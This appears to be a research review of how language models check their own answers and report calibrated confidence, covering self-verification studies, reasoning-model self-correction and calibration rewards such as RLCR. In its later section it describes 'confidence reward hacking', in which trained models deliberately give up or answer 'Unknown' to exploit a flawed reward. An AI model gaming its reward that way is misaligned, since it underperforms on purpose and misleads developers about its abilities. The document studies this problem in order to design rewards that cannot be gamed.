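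Revision raised accuracy to 79.2%, removing about 15% of the errors. The model's verdict largely determined whether it changed its answer. It replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. In each group, about a third of the replacements were right. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company, gave similar results. It accepted half of its wrong answers, and revision raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 63.2%.

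Some of the gain may come from working through the question rather than from recognising errors, because the first prompt prohibited reasoning but replies to the third often contained it. A control in which the model answered afresh with reasoning allowed would separate the two effects. GPT-4o graded all the answers, which adds some uncertainty because it agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the longer second ones.

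The evidence from stated confidence is clearer. Token probabilities were close to useless for predicting which of its wrong answers Gemma would accept, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Stated confidence reached about 0.7, so it can't be just a readout of the token probabilities. But it was no better than token probability at predicting whether the first answer was right, which is what matters to a user. On that task, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probability 0.76.

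### A verdict formed before the request

In the second prompt, a line break follows the model's answer, and the instruction to verify comes after it. Gemma is a transformer, a type of network in which each position can draw only on earlier text, so its activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on these activations to predict whether the model's verdict would be Y or N. At layer 30 of 62, about halfway through the network, a probe could already do this with an AUROC of 0.986.

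That figure is about the model's endorsement of its answer. It does not measure whether the answer is true. Gemma endorses 68% of its wrong answers, and a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would reproduce all of those mistakes. Treated as a yes-or-no score for truth, the verdict itself has an AUROC of only

$$\frac{1 + s - f}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.98 - 0.68}{2} = 0.65,$$

where $s$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the model accepts. Reading the verdict early saves a step, but it doesn't make the verdict more reliable.

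A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation patching*, which damages part of a computation and then restores one piece of it to see whether the behaviour returns. They measured the behaviour with $d'$, a statistic for how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$d' = z(s) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, $d'$ is 0.

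On the 1,000 questions in this test, $d'$ was 1.17. The researchers then replaced the input for each answer token with an average over other questions, which removed the information about which answer was being judged, and $d'$ fell to 0.09. Finally, they restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the position right after it had no effect, although a probe could also read the verdict there. The model therefore uses information at the line break to judge its answer.

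This information is also held outside the line break. When the researchers erased the activations at the line break and left everything else intact, $d'$ barely changed. Erasing those at the last token of the answer lowered $d'$ much more, and at some layers erasing both lowered it further than erasing the answer token alone. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation.

Kumaran and colleagues also claim that these activations reveal which errors the model can fix. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, they trained a probe to predict which replacements would be right. Its AUROC was 0.61, while stated confidence was near chance at 0.52. The difference is real but small, since the probe would rank a fixable error below an unfixable one almost four times in ten. The probe did better on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, with an AUROC of 0.86.

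### Accepting one's own errors

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not written. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, which makes another model's mistakes easy to spot, while its own errors come only from questions it had got wrong.

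Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made a more careful comparison with an audit called VeriMap. Six small open models that accept images as well as text answered questions from five medical datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. Medical images seem unusually hard to check. For the five models compared, the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of general image questions.

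Part of the problem is that models tend to agree with the answers they are shown. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 had accepted and, for each, showed the model a different answer to the same question. It accepted the second answer too in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where the two answers were "yes" and "no".

To find out whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors, the researchers had all six judge one another's wrong answers, 20,394 in total, without revealing which model had written each one. In a regression that adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how readily judges accepted each model's errors, all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepted 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted 78% of its own,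 and one of 8.53 would mean it accepted 93%.

Some of this may again come from the judge's knowledge, because the other models' errors include questions that the judge had answered correctly. The regression has a term for each combination of judge and question, which should account for part of that difference. A preference for familiar wording can't fully explain the result either. In a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judges favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7.1 percentage points more when the answers were wrong.

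Models rarely corrected their wrong answers even when those answers were hidden, which suggests that seeing a proposed answer isn't the only thing that misleads the judge. Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a separate count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%) became right. Pointing the models to the relevant part of the image also didn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

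A test with supplied facts suggests that many of these failures are due to weak judgement in general. Five of the models judged claims about whether the centre of a box was left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. They were correct in 57% of attempts when the prompt included the relevant coordinate, compared with 48% with no coordinate and 44% with the irrelevant one. With the relevant coordinate, they only had to compare a number with one half. Stronger models would presumably do much better on this test, so the 71.0% is a poor guide to how often stronger models accept their own errors.

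### Errors that survive five rounds

Wrongly accepting an answer matters more when a system uses the verdict as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which a fresh copy of the model judged the current answer and passed its verdict and explanation to the next attempt. After five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

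A persistent verifier's five checks are not independent chances to catch an error, because the same model looks at the same image each time and an approval gives the next attempt a reason to keep the wrong answer. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the wording of the prompt, which called for "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was favourable. This could lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

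### Turning a second answer into a test

MirageCheck, the repair that Jin and colleagues propose, applies to answers the model has already accepted. It uses the same model in separate conversations, each of which shows the model only part of the information. Suppose the model was asked which lung contains a mass, answered "the left lung" and approved its answer.

In the first stage, *Contrast*, the model answers the question again without access to its earlier answer, and this time it answers "the right lung". Then, without access to the image, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as whether the mass is on the same side as the tip of the heart. In *Measure*, a fresh copy receives the image and this question, but not the two answers. It reports that the mass is on the opposite side. In *Bind*, another copy receives that report and the two answers in random order. The tip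 of the heart normally points to the left, so the report supports "the right lung", and the system withdraws its approval of the original answer.

The second answer only helps to define something specific to look for. It doesn't count as a vote against the first, because solving the question again often repeats the error. The model then answers a smaller question than the original. Both answers are hidden from it, so it can't adjust what it sees to fit an answer it already favours. When the model could see the two answers during *Measure*, it accepted about 3 percentage points more of the wrong answers.

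Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%. It also raised the share of right answers rejected from about 19% to 36%, as calculated from the balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report. For one dataset, PMC-VQA, they report both rates directly. False acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while the share of right answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Withdrawing approvals at random, with the same rejection budget, only reduced false acceptance to 66.3%, so the method does more than make the verifier stricter.

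Even so, accepted answers are often wrong. The models were right on about 41% of questions before any check. Based on the average rates and the acceptance formula, an estimated 45% of accepted answers are right with plain self-verification and 50% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.4, about as much as Gemma's simple Y or N did on trivia, and it takes about nine model calls per answer. In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, which prevented the earlier loss but didn't produce a gain.

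### Self-correction in reasoning models

The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely questioned their own work unless a prompt told them to. Reasoning models often question theirs, writing words such as "Wait" partway through their working. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, links this habit to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction-tuning datasets he examined, the typical example contained no such correction words. In two datasets of transcripts from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

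Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training by placing the same mistake in two different positions. In one version the user's message contained it, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. He defined the *blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5% that Tsui measured. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these mistakes but didn't use it. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance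 Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found that models without training in long reasoning could recover from errors inserted into their working. They suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that is already present.

Models catch inserted mistakes more easily than the ones they make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may come from gaps in knowledge, which prompting a model to look again can't fill.

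Reasoning models also correct fewer of their answers than a reader of their transcripts might think. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked each candidate answer in the reasoning and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the time, the further reasoning left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct form of it with another. The share of cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a right one was usually below 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

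The 2% understates how many errors get fixed, because many first candidates are right and need no correction. If 75% of first candidates were right, a gain of 3 points would remove 12% of the errors, which is similar to Gemma's 15% on trivia. The count also leaves out mistakes the model notices before reaching its first candidate. Reasoning training may help most at that stage. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions with more rechecking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first candidates. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even lower yield for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after an initial answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

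Some evidence suggests that models make useful reversals earlier in their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in text, which lets researchers track its preferred answer at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. In 72% of these reversals, it abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. It ended on the right answer in 52% of reversals. Accuracy was higher in cases with a reversal, but the reversals may not have caused the improvement.

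Whether an explicit second pass helps depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. The tasks included SAT, which asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions, and the multiple-choice part of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The figures below are percentages of all questions.

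| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones, so they must have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to change. When a model starts at only 11% on multiple-choice questions, even changing answers at random could raise its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the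 strongest of these models on the exam, gained only 1.2 points because it lost nearly as many right answers as it gained.

Finding values that satisfy all the conditions in a SAT problem can require a long search, but checking a proposed set only means going through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues also found that, across a collection of reasoning tasks, revision helped more on tasks whose answers two other language models rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Most of the exam questions test expert knowledge, and a model that lacks the relevant fact has no similar list of conditions to check.

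## Rewards that make stated confidence truthful

Models can detect some of their own errors, but the usual scoring methods give no credit for admitting doubt. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of getting someone's birthday right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing still scores higher than abstaining when the chance is 1%, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

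Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers choose their data and training methods by accuracy scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they checked ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, grade this way. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. But it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

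Reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning models, builds the same incentive into training. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training adjusts the network to make high-reward answers more likely. The standard reward for reasoning is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for an abstention as for an error. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so nothing in the training keeps that number truthful.

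### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy from human exams, which is to take points away for errors. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, so answering pays only above 75%. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary grading. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, the scoring that *AA-Omniscience* uses.

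No single confidence threshold suits every use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the scoring in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A good model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They tried it on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. First, without mentioning any scoring to the models, they compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

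| Model | Right (%) | Right with safeguard | Wrong (%) | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 7 points. Most users would accept that trade, but a developer ranked on accuracy would fall in the ranking by making it. When the question stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. This included a penalty of 0, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

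Telling the models the penalty also helped when the safeguard was not used. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a real question. A reader who sees only an answer can't tell whether the model would still have given it under a stricter threshold. If the model also gave a truthful confidence number, each reader could apply their own threshold.

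### Paying for a truthful number

Damani and colleagues train models to produce such a number with a method they call *RLCR*, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score of the confidence:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. At a confidence of 0, both earn nothing.

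Let $p$ now be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score alone, the truthful confidence $q = p$ maximises the expected reward for any given answer. That reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Suppose the year of a treaty is 1912 with probability 0.6 and 1913 with probability 0.3. Answering 1912 with confidence 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering 1913 with confidence 0.3 earns 0.09. Exaggerating the confidence in 1912 to 0.9 lowers the average from 0.36 to 0.27.

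This reward is closely related to the exam penalties. Imagine that the model sits the exam at every threshold from 0 to 1 at once. Stating a confidence of $q$ means answering wherever the threshold is below $q$ and abstaining wherever it is above. If the exam at threshold $t$ carries a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total for a right answer is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and the total for a wrong one is

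$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, that weighting the thresholds differently gives other rewards with the same basic incentives. So the two proposals differ mainly in that an exam penalty fixes the threshold before the model answers, while a stated confidence lets the reader choose it.

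### Why the choice of scoring rule matters

The Brier score is only one of many proper scoring rules. The best known alternative is the *log loss*, which charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It also makes the truthful confidence the best one for any given answer. But if it replaces the Brier score in the reward, an honest best effort earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

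on average, which is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$. A model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as gibberish, with a confidence close to 0. It forgoes the point for correctness, but its confidence is nearly perfect and it loses almost nothing.

The table shows the average reward for giving the most likely answer with a truthful confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 gets a reward of about 0 in every column, so a negative entry means that answering wrongly on purpose gets a higher reward.

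| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus Brier score (RLCR) | Minus twice the Brier score | Minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, giving up is the better strategy whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. Doubling the weight of the Brier score has the same effect below 0.5. Damani and colleagues attribute the problem with log loss to its being unbounded. The penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness can always offset it.

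### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Answering a HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs, but the researchers left out one of the two relevant paragraphs in a third of the prompts and both in another third. The model could therefore answer many questions only from memory or by guessing. For each question, it wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally its confidence in the answer.

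They trained a second copy with the correctness-only reward and estimated its confidence in its answers in several ways: asking for it in the prompt, averaging the token probabilities of the answer, and training another full copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict whether the answer was right. They tested all of these on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

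| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, token probabilities | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
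| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.03, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The correctness-only figures are what a model would get if it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time. Its calibration error would be 0.37, and its AUROC would be 0.5, as it is for any constant confidence.

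Much of the improvement comes from lowering that constant. Replacing every "100%" with "63%" would reduce the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's Brier score is 0.21, so this single correction would achieve more than four fifths of its gain on this measure.

The AUROC of 0.69 is the better guide to what a user gains. At that level, a wrong answer would get higher confidence than a right one roughly three times in ten, so many errors remain among the higher-confidence answers. Token probabilities from the correctness-only model did slightly better, at 0.72. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC held at 0.68 while that of the token probabilities fell to 0.60. Neither average shows whether the learned confidence is lower on errors the model makes every time.

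Calibration also got worse on questions unlike those in training, where the error was 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness, but still large for anyone who wants to take a stated 80% at face value. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the different ones. The sum should not exceed 1, since only one answer can be right. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher on other questions, so the model was giving substantial confidence to contradictory answers.

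The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output was less than half as long. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy hardly changed (72.7% compared with 72.9%). The separate classifier, a second model trained to grade the first, also reached 0.10 and had a higher AUROC than RLCR, 0.78 against 0.67, but RLCR takes less compute because it needs only one model. A variant of RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC after a short warm-up on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning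 model. But the variant's accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, possibly because it lost some of its earlier knowledge during the warm-up.

Confidence trained this way can also be used to improve answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. Althoubi found no such benefit, but used confidence signals from models without this kind of training.

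In all these experiments, $p$ is the chance that the grader will accept the answer. On HotpotQA the grader required an exact text match, so a correct answer in the wrong form counted as an error. A perfectly trained model would learn to lower its confidence when its wording might not match the answer key. Tan, Lin and colleagues list such grading noise as a limitation of their study because it can affect the model's stated confidence.

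### Models that learn to give up

Damani and colleagues identified the loophole in log loss mathematically. Tan, Lin and colleagues then worked out which rewards have such loopholes and tested whether models learn to exploit them during training. In what they call *confidence reward hacking*, a model gives a wrong answer, or an abstention that the grader counts as wrong, because stating low confidence in a response that is sure to fail earns more reward than an honest attempt.

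Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. For the truthful confidence to be best, a small change in $q$ must gain nothing at $q = p$, so

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

for every $p$. In addition, $f$ must never fall as confidence rises and $g$ must never rise. An honest best effort then earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and with the first condition its slope simplifies to

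$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

If this slope is never negative, improving the chance of a right answer never lowers the reward. The last condition, therefore, is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Because $f$ rises and $g$ falls, we only need to check this at confidences close to 0.

That gives a quick test for any proposed reward. If the Brier score has weight $k$, a right answer with confidence near 0 earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ can't be more than 1. RLCR uses 1, the largest safe weight. Log loss fails the test because a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$, which falls without limit as the confidence $q$ approaches 0.

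Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with these rewards and others. When they rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for rewards that include correctness.

| Questions | Correctness only | Minus Brier score (RLCR) | Minus twice the Brier score | Minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
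| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

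On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards led the model to give up completely. On HotpotQA-Modified, which again had paragraphs missing, it gave up selectively. Doubling the Brier score in the reward cut accuracy by 16% on the easy questions, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones, compared with the model trained only for correctness. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Selective hacking could be hard for a developer to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model abandons the hardest questions.

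The theory predicts which rewards a model can exploit, but not how far it will exploit them. On the hard BigMath problems the model was right only about a third of the time, well below the threshold of 0.5, yet doubling the Brier score barely changed its accuracy. This may be because a model that can't tell hard problems from easy ones can only respond to its average chance of success. That chance is probably high across BigMath, but on DeepMath-103K it is below one half at two of the three difficulty levels. Missing paragraphs are easier to notice than a problem's difficulty, which would explain the selective pattern on HotpotQA-Modified. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

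It is also debatable how bad some of this behaviour is. "Unknown" at a confidence of 0 is an honest response to a question whose relevant paragraphs are missing. On an exam with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it would score better on average than guessing whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. But someone brainstorming might gladly take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that has learned to give up won't provide one. Tan, Lin and colleagues don't settle whether a model that lacks the information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with almost no confidence.

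Log loss can be made safe by giving it less weight and restricting the range of confidence. The researchers reduced its weight to about 0.19, which meets their conditions for confidences above 1/203. Accuracy then stayed close to its level under correctness-only training on all four sets of questions.

### Choosing which way to be wrong

All the safe rewards are highest in expectation when the stated confidence is truthful, but they differ in how much expected reward a model loses by overstating or understating it. With the RLCR reward the loss is $(q-p)^2$, so overstating by 0.2 reduces the expected reward as much as understating by 0.2. Tan, Lin and colleagues built rewards that penalise one direction more than the other. One of them, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating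 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, whereas with RLCR either one lowers it by 0.04.

A perfectly trained model would state 0.7 under both rewards. Real models miss this target, and they tended to err in the direction that the reward penalised less. Tan, Lin and colleagues ordered eight rewards from the most lenient towards overconfidence (correctness-only) to the strictest (the hybrid). Overconfidence generally decreased as the rewards became stricter in the three small models they trained. Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K was an exception, which they attribute to answers in an invalid format.

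A strict reward could suit a medical service, where false confidence is harmful, but it may also reduce accuracy. On the easy DeepMath-103K problems, the model trained with the hybrid answered only 33.1% correctly, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training and 51.1% for RLCR. The hybrid meets all the conditions for a reward that can't be gamed, so those conditions don't guarantee that training will go well.

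### Several answers at once

RLCR attaches a confidence to a single answer, so a reader who sees an answer at 40% doesn't learn what the alternatives are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the model lists several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward counts how many are right and subtracts the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. Where only one answer can be right, the researchers also require the confidences to total at most 1, so the model can't give high confidence to two contradictory answers. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, one trained model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

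They compared this with drawing three separate answers from an ordinary single-answer RLCR model, using Qwen3-8B and a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be right. On a measure of how many correct diagnoses each model found, the new model scored 0.77 and the single-answer model 0.65, and the new model used about a third as much text. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list is therefore more useful to a doctor deciding what to rule out than to someone who reads only the first answer.

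### What frontier laboratories have disclosed

The models in these training experiments have between about 2 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier systems have. Less public evidence exists about the rewards that the largest developers use. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI as their affiliation, cite documents from two developers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

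The first is a statement of intent and the second is a way of testing a finished model, so neither shows how the companies reward their models in training. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have low rates of wrong answers on *AA-Omniscience*, which could result from rewards that penalise errors or from other methods, such as training on written examples of when to decline.

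## What training for self-recognition teaches

A truthful confidence number is only as good as the evidence behind it. Rewards such as RLCR give a model an incentive to report its best estimate, but they don't determine what it bases that estimate on. A model might learn which topics it usually gets wrong and lower its confidence in every answer on those topics, right or wrong. It might learn to report how strongly it favours one answer, and so give high confidence to self-consistent errors. Or it might learn to recognise signs that a particular answer is wrong. Any of these would improve calibration, and an average score over many questions doesn't show which one the model has learned.

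### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained base models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, before writing an answer, the chance that they would answer a question correctly. The researchers called this "P(IK)", short for "I know". For each TriviaQA question, they drew 30 answers from the model at a temperature of 1 and graded them. They then added a small output layer that produces a single number, and trained the whole network so that this number predicted the grades.

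On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were very well calibrated. To see how far this carried over to other tasks, the researchers compared a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version had trained on the school mathematics problems. The table gives each version's AUROC.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
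|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Discrimination stayed above chance on every task, so some of what the models learned on trivia applied elsewhere, and it transferred better in larger models. Calibration often failed to transfer. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

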